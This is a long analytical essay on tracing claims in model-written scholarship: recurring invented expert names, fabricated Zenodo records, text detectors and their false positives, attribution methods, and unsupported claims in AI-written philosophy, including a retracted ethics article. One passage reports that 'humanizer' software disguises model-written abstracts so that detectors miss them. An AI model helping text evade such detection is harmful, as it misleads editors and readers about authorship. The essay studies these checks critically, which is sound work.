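Most words don't indicate whether a model wrote a text. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined 14,484 word forms in scientific papers and found that 796 surged after 2022 and 71 rose and then dropped. Mathematical writing hardly changed. Word counts can therefore show that a field uses models heavily, but they are poor evidence of whether a single paper did.

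### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Invented names can be more specific. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini to make up experts. They used 30 prompts for a single expert and up to 60 more for pairs and trios, then searched the web and academic databases for the names that kept coming up.

Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, named its single expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, using the name up to 23% of the time. When asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of responses.

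In Brzozowski and Chung's figures, Vasquez and Chen appeared together about twice as often as chance predicts across all nine Claude versions. This is weaker than their claim that the pair occurs together far more often than chance would predict. In Sonnet 4's pair responses, Vasquez appeared in 60% and Chen in 30%, so chance alone would put them together in 18%. For tracing a text, though, the size of this effect matters less than how rarely two real experts with these names would appear on the same page.

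The largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the research centre CERN where anyone can upload a paper and get a permanent identifier. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journals that don't exist, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and found 1,655 records with false publication details. The records gave dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registry's timestamps showed that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026.

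The timestamps and missing journals are strong evidence that the papers were fabricated, but the evidence that a model wrote them is weaker. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, but only 77 of the records list her, and the other frequent names, such as Liam Chen and Sofia Jensen, were not favoured by the tested models. Brzozowski and Chung stress that they found her without searching for her name. However, they took the two journal titles from papers credited to their invented authors, so her appearance is less surprising than it sounds. Still, the automated upload of about 25 records a day makes it likely that a model wrote the whole batch.

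Real people are called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, so readers need to check a name against the stated employer and field. The names also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced Vasquez in only 6% of single-expert responses and never produced the pair. In *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Brzozowski told 404 Media that the names may soon stop identifying particular models, because pages containing them are now entering every developer's training data.

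### Detectors and experienced readers

Text detectors analyze the prose itself, and the best are now very accurate on whole documents. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram, a commercial detector, with general-purpose models given only a text and a prompt. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested human readers on magazine and news articles.

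| Judge | Model-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |
| Five frequent users of models, majority vote (Russell and colleagues) | 99.3% | 0 of 150 |
| The same five, individually | 59% to 97% | 1% to 12% |
| Four people who rarely or never write with models | 57% | 52% |

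One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram, but outside research supports the detector's low error rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that Pangram's was the only tool they tested that kept false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

The readers without experience did about as well as if they had guessed, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Experienced readers did much better, but one alone is still much less reliable than a panel. In one round, one of the five experienced readers wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles.

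Detectors can do worse outside the benchmarks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open version of Pangram, set to a false-positive rate of 1% on benchmark text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only control web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, though the paper warns that its method overstates these rates. The difference in false-positive rates matters when most texts are written by humans. Suppose a model wrote 50 of 1,000 papers, and a detector catches 97% of those 50. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, almost every flag is correct. At 4.5%, the detector also flags about 43 human-written papers, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

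Scholarly prose raises a further problem, because many authors have a model polish what they wrote. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested an earlier version of Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after a model had reworded them to improve the prose. Both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the model's versions once these had been run through a "humanizer", software that disguises model-written text. An author who openly used a model for polishing would therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who generated the whole abstract and disguised it.

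Pangram also flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts in their original form, compared with 2% in chemistry. It flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so the likelier explanation is that more theologians now write with models. Karr and colleagues instead treat the difference as uneven performance between fields.

### Who gets wrongly accused

In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, as Weixin Liang (2025) recounts in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems*. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

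Newer results depend heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple method that measures how predictable the words are. Editing by a human professional raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

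Universities have nonetheless accused students on poor evidence. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes complaints to the higher-education ombudsman for England and Wales. One student had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language, and a panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. A student with autism was suspected twice because of detection software and cleared both times.

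A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts an institution counts as AI. GPTZero labels text "AI", "human" or "mixed", with a level of confidence. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), counting mixed and less confident verdicts as AI raised GPTZero's false positives about tenfold.

### From the prose to the claim

Knowing whether a model wrote the prose doesn't establish whether a model thought of the claim. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge a text's ideas separately from its wording. When people had written up a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of the texts, and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. All the scores for these texts are multiples of 2%, which suggests that there were about 50 of them. The models also judged each document as a whole, so their verdicts can't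 show where a single sentence came from.

Telling which model wrote a text is harder than telling that a model wrote it. Fable 5.2 named the right company for nearly all texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which could explain the resemblance.

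### Removing a passage from the context

Someone who can rerun the model can find out what in its context led to a claim. They remove one passage, leave everything else alone, and measure how much the claim's probability changes. For a claim *c*, a context *D* and a passage *s*, the effect is

effect(*s*) = ln *P*(*c* | *D*) − ln *P*(*c* | *D* without *s*).

In this example with made-up probabilities, the model gives the false sentence "Nagel concludes that physicalism is false" a probability of 0.010 when the whole extract is in its context. Without the remark on page 437 that a physical account of experience seems impossible, the probability falls to 0.001, so the effect of that remark is ln 10, or about 2.3. Without the sentence on page 446 that refutes the claim, the probability rises to 0.015, so the effect of that sentence is about −0.4.

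So the remark on page 437 helped cause the claim but doesn't support it, because Nagel doesn't reach that conclusion. A citation that a model attaches to its own sentence may pass an entailment check, which tests whether the source supports the claim, but fail a removal test, which tests whether the source helped cause it, or the reverse.

Removing one passage at a time can miss a cause when two passages make the same point, because the other is still there. ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes many random combinations of passages and uses the results to estimate how much each passage influenced the answer. The passages can include the model's own earlier sentences, so the method can also show whether an invented claim near the start of an answer led to another one later.

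If the model gives the claim the same probability without the documents in its prompt, the claim probably came from the weights. Rerunning the chatbots' answers about bixonimania without the search results would have shown whether they had learned about the disease in training or from those results. A reader of a finished paper can't run this test, because the prompt and the documents are usually gone.

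### Searching the training data

Tracing a claim to training data requires access to that data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace (2025) finds long stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in that data. Desai and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can do this for the leading commercial models.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the output. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, because it could have learned it from many others or put it together from common phrases. The matching document may also disagree with the claim. A search for "physicalism must be false" would find Nagel's paper, which uses those words to warn against that conclusion. Finding no match proves little too, because a model can learn a claim from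 text that words it differently.

The invented names show how hard such causes are to identify. Brzozowski and Chung describe a blogger's attempt to trace Gemini's "Aris Thorne" to a public collection of science-fiction descriptions, in which "Dr. Thorne" appears 204 times. That may explain the surname, but not why Gemini used "Aris" so consistently, and the blogger had not noticed the full name as a unit.

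The direct test would be to train the model again without the document and see whether the claim disappears, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *f* is the log probability of the claim, and *L*(*z*, θ) is the training loss on document *z*. ∇ is the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each weight changes, and *H* describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. The formula estimates how the weights would shift if the document had counted slightly more in training, then how that shift would change the claim's probability. A positive result means the document made the claim more likely.

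In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential training documents tended to share the output's theme more than its wording, which is another reason not to rely on text matches. The results only approximate how much a document influenced an output, and a joke or a planted preprint can strongly influence a claim without supporting it.

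### Who answers for the claim

Most publishers allow authors to use language models but forbid them to list a model as an author. An author has to be able to explain the work, correct it and face the consequences if it is fraudulent, and a model can do none of these. In an editorial for the *Journal of Science Communication*, Joubert and Riedlinger state the journal's rule that the listed authors are responsible for accuracy. According to 404 Media, arXiv now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work.

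Courts apply the same principle. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. When nobody has signed the text, responsibility can fall on whoever deployed the model. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

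A person can be responsible for a claim without being guilty of misconduct. Research misconduct usually means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and under US federal rules the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism because an invented reference gives false credit instead of taking credit from someone else. It argues that such a reference can be misconduct when citations serve as a paper's data, as they might in a review that counts studies.

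An author therefore has to correct an unsupported claim wherever it came from, and the journal doesn't need to prove that a model wrote it. Proof matters when an author is accused of using a model without disclosing it. In that case, drafts, saved prompts and the author's own account of how the text was produced should carry more weight than a detector's score or a suspicious phrase.

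## What goes wrong when a model writes philosophy?

A medical paper gets most of its support from data and other papers, which a checker can look at. A philosophy paper is meant to get much of its support from its own argument, and many of its factual claims are about what other philosophers think. It is therefore less effective to split a philosophy paper into single claims and search for evidence on each one. The only support for a conclusion on page 9 may be a premise on page 2, and a program that compares each sentence with outside sources won't connect them.

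Good philosophy is also often hard to read, so a confusing passage may still be sound. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on a news site for academic philosophers, describes giving Claude a half-written paper and struggling to follow some of the reasoning in the text it produced. The commenter had always assumed that a human author's difficult passages made sense and were worth the effort, but had no such confidence in Claude's. A referee who doesn't know that a model wrote a passage will probably assume that it makes sense, and may fill in a missing step without noticing that it was missing.

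In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), two philosophers describe what they have seen as editors and referees. Kenny Easwaran had suspected that about a dozen submissions were largely AI-written, and thought only one was promising enough to send to a referee. Some set up a formal apparatus and never used it, or promised an argument that never came. Daniel Greco has seen papers that run on for pages with very little content. But weak papers arouse suspicion more easily than good ones, so these reports don't show how good model-written philosophy usually is.

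Anyone can catch a missing argument by reading to the end of the paper, but other unsupported claims in philosophical prose are harder to find.

### Five kinds of unsupported claim

These constructed examples all concern Nagel's paper about bats or the debate around it.

| Kind of claim | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| A position credited to someone who doesn't hold it | "Nagel defends dualism, the view that the mind is not physical." |
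| An invented consensus | "Most philosophers accept that physicalism cannot explain consciousness." |
| An objection nobody has made | "A standard objection is that bats sleep for most of the day, which makes them a poor test case." |
| An appeal to intuition presented as a finding | "Reflection shows that no textbook could teach anyone what echolocation is like." |
| A "therefore" that doesn't follow | "We cannot know what it is like to be a bat. Therefore a bat's experience is not a physical process." |

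A reader can check the claim about dualism by opening Nagel's paper, where he warns against concluding that physicalism is false. Other attributions take more interpretation to check. Sam Duncan, a teacher, says in the comments on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* that he can often tell when students have used AI because their essays stress the importance of fairness and integrity to act utilitarians, and of patience and authenticity to Aristotle. Act utilitarians judge an act only by how much well-being it produces compared with the alternatives, so fairness matters to them only through its effects.

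The Aristotle example is less clear-cut. Aristotle does describe a virtue of handling anger well, and some translators call it "patience", so whether a student finds the word by searching may depend on the translation. To settle whether the essay is right, someone has to work out what Aristotle meant and what the essay meant by "patience".

### What most philosophers accept

Real data exist for some claims about consensus. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey, which collected the views of about 1,800 philosophers on 100 questions. 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% towards non-physicalism. 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, meaning a special difficulty in explaining why physical processes come with experience at all.

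A writer could cite the 62% figure to support the constructed sentence about consensus, and a critic could cite the 52% figure against it. Neither figure settles the matter, because someone can think that consciousness is very hard to explain and still expect a physical explanation. The survey also doesn't cover most of the narrow points that papers describe as widely accepted, such as whether the bat example is the weakest part of Nagel's paper.

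Some evidence from meteorology suggests that models overstate agreement even when they are given the literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools on 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a flow of warm air from Spain that can bring thunderstorms to north-western Europe. Three tools received all the articles and wrote a synthesis. They made the literature look more united than it was, and one repeated a description of the plume that appears in several articles but conflicts with the original definition. That description would have passed an entailment check against any of those articles.

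Philosophers disagree more than meteorologists do, so the problem could easily be worse in philosophy, though this test can't confirm that. To support a claim about consensus, a model has to work out how several papers relate to each other. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, notes that the tools still struggle with this, although they have become better at summarising single papers.

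### Objections and intuitions

To justify calling the objection about sleeping bats "standard", a writer would have to find several critics who had raised it. A search that finds none doesn't prove that the objection is new, because someone could have raised it in a talk or a seminar.

An invented objection can make a paper look stronger than it is. Nagel's argument needs only the assumption that bats have some experience, so how long they sleep is irrelevant. A paper could dismiss the objection in two sentences and appear to have answered Nagel's critics while ignoring what they wrote. Changing the wording to "one might object" would remove the false claim that someone had raised the objection and let readers judge it on its merits, though it would still be a bad objection.

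Philosophers often appeal to how a case strikes them, and "it seems to me that no textbook could teach this" is an honest way to do it. Writing "reflection shows" instead presents the same intuition as a result. If a model wrote the sentence, it is also unclear whose reflection it refers to, unless the author has thought about the case and agrees.

Experimental philosophers run surveys to measure how many people share an intuition, so "most people judge that" is a checkable claim. But a widely shared intuition can be wrong. In 1982 Frank Jackson published a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen it. Most readers feel that she learns something when she first sees red, and Jackson used this to argue against physicalism. He later became a physicalist, although the thought experiment had not changed, and no survey would have shown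 which of his two views was correct.

### Checking a "therefore"

Formal reconstruction means writing out an argument's premises and conclusion so that anyone can test whether the conclusion follows. In the constructed example, let *K* stand for "we can know what it is like to be a bat" and *P* for "a bat's experience is a physical process". The argument is then

¬*K*, therefore ¬*P*,

where ¬ means "not". The argument is invalid because *K* could be false while *P* is true. In that case bats would have physical experiences that we can't know about, so the premise would be true and the conclusion false.

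Adding a premise repairs it:

*P* → *K*, ¬*K*, therefore ¬*P*.

The new premise is that if a bat's experience is a physical process, we can know what the experience is like. The conclusion now follows, and a proof-checking program could confirm that it does. But the program couldn't check whether the new premise is true, and a physicalist has good reason to reject it. A process might be physical even though humans lack the concepts or senses to know what it is like to undergo it.

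The reconstruction also depends on reading the sentence correctly. "Know" might mean knowing facts about the bat or being able to imagine its experience. An argument that uses one meaning in a premise and the other in the conclusion can look valid if both are symbolized as *K*, so someone has to interpret the prose before a program can check the logic. If a model wrote the prose, there may also be no intended premise to recover.

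### When the prompt demands references

Telling a model to cite a source for everything may not prevent these problems, because the model may invent sources. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) tested such instructions on 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. They used software to check the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such demands, the models more often made unsupported conceptual claims instead of inventing references.

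This study is small, averaging nine documents per system, and the documents were not specifically about philosophy. The pattern is plausible, though, because asking a model for a reference doesn't give it a source. An editor who checked only references would also catch many of the faults in the heavily cited documents but few of those in the unconstrained ones, even if the claims in the unconstrained documents were no better supported.

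### The Enhanced Games article

In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published "Panem, corticoids and circenses", an article by Alexis Demas about the Enhanced Games, a sporting competition that permits performance-enhancing drugs. Gibson (2026) recounts in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* that Demas argued the games undermine ethical and health standards and redefine athletic excellence for the worse.

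In March 2026 another journal, *Bioethics*, published a critique by Ognjen Arandjelović. He alleged that the article relied on weak reasoning and exaggerated claims and was inconsistent about risk and autonomy. He also alleged that some of its references were fabricated and others did not support the claims they accompanied, and he took these problems as signs of AI use. In a passage that Gibson quotes, he warned that in medical ethics, "ethics language can launder factual unreliability". He was troubled that reviewers, editors and readers all seemed to have missed the false citations.

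The *Journal of Medical Ethics* investigated and retracted the article in July 2026, eleven months after publishing it. According to the notice, reproduced in Information for Practice's *Retraction* (2026), the references cited to support the article's arguments do not exist. The journal attributes the false references to undeclared AI use with too little oversight, which it considers a form of misrepresentation. Demas reported having written the text and used generative AI to help understand the sources. The journal found that Demas had not adequately verified the references.

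The journal has therefore confirmed the allegation about non-existent references. Arandjelović's charges of weak reasoning and misused references are not among its stated reasons for the retraction and remain unconfirmed. If Demas's account is accurate, a person wrote the prose and AI was responsible for the references, so an editor who relied on a text detector could have passed the article.

### What a reference check would have caught

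Udo Schuklenk, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada and an editor of *Bioethics*, wrote an editorial that accompanied the critique. He said that the automated reference check that Wiley, the publisher of *Bioethics*, gives its editors would have eliminated Demas's manuscript before peer review. He was surprised that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* either had no such check or hadn't used it. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes another part of the editorial, about a recent batch of ten or more submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content. Schuklenk wrote that "nothing made much sense" in them and that their authors often gave false university affiliations. He suspected that someone was testing the journal's detection systems.

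He is probably right that a reference check would have stopped Demas's article. But it would not have caught misused references to real works, and it would not have helped with the five constructed sentences about bats, because they contain no references.

The editorial describes Wiley's screening for AI-generated content as only "possibly" helpful. Schuklenk's July blog post, *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), is much harsher about detection tools, calling them unreliable and easy to defeat with light editing. He wants journals to require a guarantor instead, a named person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they aren't. Brian Leiter suggests one such consequence on his widely read philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*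 (2026). Anyone caught submitting fraudulent AI-generated citations would be barred for five years from every journal that adopted the policy.

A guarantor can easily confirm that a book exists, but it is harder to vouch for an argument's validity or for the claim that a view is widely held, because an honest author can be wrong about either. Schuklenk leaves referees to judge whether the argument is sound and whether the evidence justifies the conclusions.

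### Machine-written referee reports

Some referees may be giving that job to a model. Daily Nous reports that a philosophy PhD student in the United States submitted a paper to a well-known journal. One referee recommended rejection, and the other sent detailed, mostly positive comments and suggested substantial revisions. The student was grateful for both reports until someone remarked that the positive one read like AI. Several detectors then rated it entirely AI-generated, though the student acknowledged that such tools aren't very reliable.

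The evidence about philosophy consists of individual suspicions like this one. Another philosopher, Daniel Weltman, commented that he was 95% sure a model had written one report he received. In *what to do about ai referee reports*, the economist Gans guesses that models wrote all or a large part of about half the reviews of his recent papers. One sign he mentions is a complaint that a paper has no formal proofs when they are in the appendix. Such a complaint is an unsupported claim about the paper, although human referees also fail to read appendices.

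Publishers have different rules on how referees may use AI. According to Daily Nous, Oxford Academic bars referees from uploading manuscripts to generative AI tools, and Elsevier bars them from using AI to assess a paper or even to polish the report. Taylor & Francis allows referees to polish their reports with AI.

One commenter on the post gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rough draft of about 5,000 words that ignored a major relevant literature. The commenter knew about the gap and wanted to see whether the model would find it, but it didn't. The model raised a couple of trivial worries, one of which rested on a misunderstanding, and called the paper publishable with minor revisions. A human colleague later found that one of the paper's inferences depended on a questionable assumption, which the model had also missed, and the commenter had to rethink much of the paper.

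So the model missed a faulty "therefore" of the same kind as the one about bats. A defender of AI refereeing replied that "evaluate this draft" is a poor instruction and that models do better with narrow tasks, such as extracting the premises of one section and checking whether the conclusion follows. That is plausible, but the defender gave no example, and Weltman asked for one. Opus 4.6 is also no longer one of the leading models. The case still shows that a favourable report from a model is weak evidence that an argument works, though one draft can't show how often models miss such gaps.

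### Sounding like Dennett

The best-known experiment on model-written philosophy seems at first to favour the models. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

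The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and 98 ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

This was impressive for a model from 2020, but the experiment tested only how closely the model's answers resembled Dennett's, not whether they were well argued or whether he would have agreed with them. Experts who picked one of the model's answers credited Dennett with words he had not written, though some of those answers may have matched his views quite well. Even people who know a philosopher's work can't rely on how a position sounds to tell whether it has been misattributed, and have to check the text.

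### PhilLit and other uses of models

*Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* describes PhilLit, a tool that Johannes Himmelreich and Marco Meyer built to help philosophers find their way around an unfamiliar literature. It runs on Claude and searches only academic sources, such as PhilPapers and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. It produces an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around the main debates and positions, with an annotated bibliography. The tool checks the details of each reference, such as author, title and page range, against bibliographic databases and deletes any it can't confirm. A reference may therefore lack a volume number, but Himmelreich and Meyer say the bibliography won't contain fabrications.

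That would deal with invented references, but not with the harder question of whether the overview describes the cited positions correctly. Himmelreich and Meyer acknowledge that they don't know how accurate or perceptive the reviews are. When they announced the tool in early 2026, they were planning two studies in which philosophers would test it on topics they knew well. This is the right test because a specialist can spot a misattributed view or an invented consensus that a database search would not reveal. They also intend the overview as a starting point for reading, which gives users a chance to find its mistakes.

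Some philosophers have had good results with ordinary chatbots. In the comments on Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*, Eric Steinhart describes asking GPT-5 about the work of the physicist Xiao-Gang Wen. He had read several of Wen's papers but couldn't tell which parts were established science and which were speculation. GPT-5 sorted the parts into established, fairly secure and speculative. Steinhart went back to the papers and concluded that GPT-5 had not hallucinated.

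Checking the papers was the right thing to do, and it is good evidence that GPT-5 described Wen's ideas accurately. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 sorted them correctly. Steinhart asked because he couldn't tell from the papers what other physicists accepted, so rereading them could only partly answer his question.

A more public success came in August 2026, when *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. He compares himself to a PhD student's heavy-handed supervisor. The article shows that a model can write most of a paper that meets a demanding journal's standards,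 at least when a professional philosopher chooses the thesis and corrects the drafts.

Many authors who use models can't supervise them in this way. Easwaran thinks some of the weak submissions he rejected came from people who were working in an unfamiliar discipline or language and relied on AI to get the conventions of philosophy right. He often found an interesting idea in these papers and wrote to tell the authors where the argument was missing.

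## How far should readers trust scholarship and philosophy written by a model?

Readers of philosophy journals already come across model-written prose. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. The figure depends on which detector he uses and how he sets its false-positive threshold. A cautious reader might check every claim in such a paper before believing it, but that takes a lot of work.

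### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a paper makes 40 factual claims, and each has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is unsupported is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

To bring the chance of at least one unsupported claim among the 40 down to 5%, the rate for each claim would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one in 780. Checking all 40 claims at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours, and every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the checks.

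None of this is unique to models. Baethge and Jergas found serious errors in 8% of medical references. A 2% rate would compare well with that, although the two figures measure different things.

Errors in a real paper are rarely independent, because one misreading can produce several bad claims. Suppose the 40 claims fall into eight groups of five, and the claims in each group are either all supported or all unsupported. With the same 2% rate, the chance of at least one unsupported claim falls to 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, but a paper with any unsupported claims will have at least five. If all 40 claims formed a single group, the chance would be only 2%. The average number of unsupported claims is 0.8 in every case.

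Spot checks are more useful when errors cluster. If a paper has one isolated error, a reader who checks ten of the 40 claims has a 25% chance of finding it. With the eight groups, checking one claim from each would reveal every problem, provided the reader knew which claims belonged together. It is reasonable to guess that claims belong together if they rest on the same source or the same reading of a philosopher.

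If a paper's conclusion depends on five of its claims, and errors in those claims are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the five is unsupported. It makes sense to check these claims first.

### Do readers check less as models improve?

If 10% of a model's claims are unsupported, a reader who checks them will find a problem about once in every ten checks. If only 2% are, it takes about fifty checks, and many people would give up before then and lose most of the benefit of the better model. In a paper with 40 claims, the first model makes four unsupported claims on average, and a reader who checks three-quarters of the paper's claims will miss about one. The second model makes 0.8 on average, so a reader who checks nothing will miss nearly as many.

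The evidence that philosophers check models' work less as models improve is anecdotal. One commenter on Daily Nous said that people were much more sceptical of models not so long ago. Another, Matthew Braham, had Claude mark 49 exam answers that he had also marked himself. He concluded that Claude had done better, because he had tired, drifted off and gone through runs of leniency and harshness. This is one teacher's judgment of his own marking, but it suggests that attention fades in repetitive checking, whoever wrote the text. Neither commenter tracked the same readers over time, so their comments can't show that better models make people check less.

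Zhao and colleagues compared preprints with their journal versions and found that reviewers miss most fabricated references. Few readers will do better, so most have to rely on other evidence, such as who wrote a paper, to decide how far to trust it.

### Schwitzgebel's argument about authorship

In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject AI-written submissions. His argument, which Daily Nous excerpted, runs roughly as follows:

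1. Readers have too little time and expertise to judge every text purely on its merits.
2. They therefore need evidence about how good a text's reasoning is likely to be, which he calls evidence about evidence.
3. If an expert wrote the text, that is better evidence than if a model wrote it and an expert approved it.
4. So readers have reason to give expert-written work more attention and trust, and journals have reason to insist on it.

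The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Schwitzgebel thinks experts choose words in response to distinctions they may not realize they've noticed. An expert who reads a finished draft can easily let an approximate word pass, and won't always know what they would have written instead.

For example, a model might write that Nagel "doubts that physicalism is true". A specialist skimming the draft could accept this, because Nagel does raise serious difficulties for physicalism. But writing from scratch, the same specialist would probably have made a different claim, that Nagel thinks we don't yet understand how physicalism could be true.

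How much weaker approval is depends on how the person works. Some authors dictate a full draft, have a model tidy it and then edit the result, so most of the thoughts and much of the wording are the author's own. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument also finds newer models good at identifying what a writer meant but didn't quite manage to say.

Dale Miller replies that publication may already supply the evidence Schwitzgebel wants. When Miller finds a paper online, knowing that a competent philosopher wrote it helps him decide whether to read it. But publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy, is such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity matters much less.

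Whether this works depends on how strict the journal is. As an invented example, suppose 30% of expert-written submissions are good and 5% of model-written ones are. Two journals each accept 60% of the good papers, but the lenient one also accepts 5% of the bad papers and the strict one only 0.5%.

| | Good among submissions | Good among papers in the lenient journal | Good among papers in the strict journal |
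|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| Model-written | 5% | 39% | 86% |

Authorship matters a great deal to readers of the lenient journal but makes only a modest difference to readers of the strict one. A pseudonymous commenter objected to Miller that papers vary dramatically in quality even at some top journals, and that authors have usually thought about their topic far more deeply than the referees. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he wasn't sure he should prefer a paper by a human whose work he doesn't know to one by an AI.

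Peer review may also be lax about the faults that models are prone to. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published Demas's article with non-existent references, which the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics institute, takes as a sign of a systemic breakdown in quality control. Referees use models too. A 2024 study cited by Daily Nous found that models had written 7% to 17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science papers. Publication in a journal is therefore better evidence that somebody found the argument interesting than that anybody checked the sources.

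### Can a journal enforce a rule about authorship?

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's word choice but doesn't think journals should require human authorship. Rules against plagiarism work because an editor can find the original and show it to everyone, but model-written text has no such original. Without a public test, he argues, enforcement would depend on authors' pledges and editors' hunches. That would favor authors whom editors already trust and those who know what a given group of readers will take for human prose. Peer review could then no longer be anonymous, even in name.

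Jessie Ewesmont replied that borderline cases don't prevent editors from rejecting clear ones, and that an announced rule will put some people off submitting. The best detectors are now very accurate on documents written entirely by a model, which strengthens this reply. They help much less with mixed or disguised text, where Alshanetsky's objection still holds.

Pledges alone seem to work badly. A commenter in the same discussion cites research by He and Bu (2025) in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) suggests that this is because authors who disclose substantial help, as journals require, damage their reputations by doing so, which gives those with the most to disclose the most reason not to.

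### Is a model's text anyone's testimony?

Schwitzgebel's argument concerns the quality of the text. Another argument concerns whether anybody stands behind it:

1. A reader who takes a writer's word for something relies on a person who has reasons for the claim, stakes a reputation on it and can answer questions about it.
2. Nobody is in that position with regard to a sentence that a model wrote.
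3. So the reader has nobody's word to take, and people shouldn't publish such sentences as their own.

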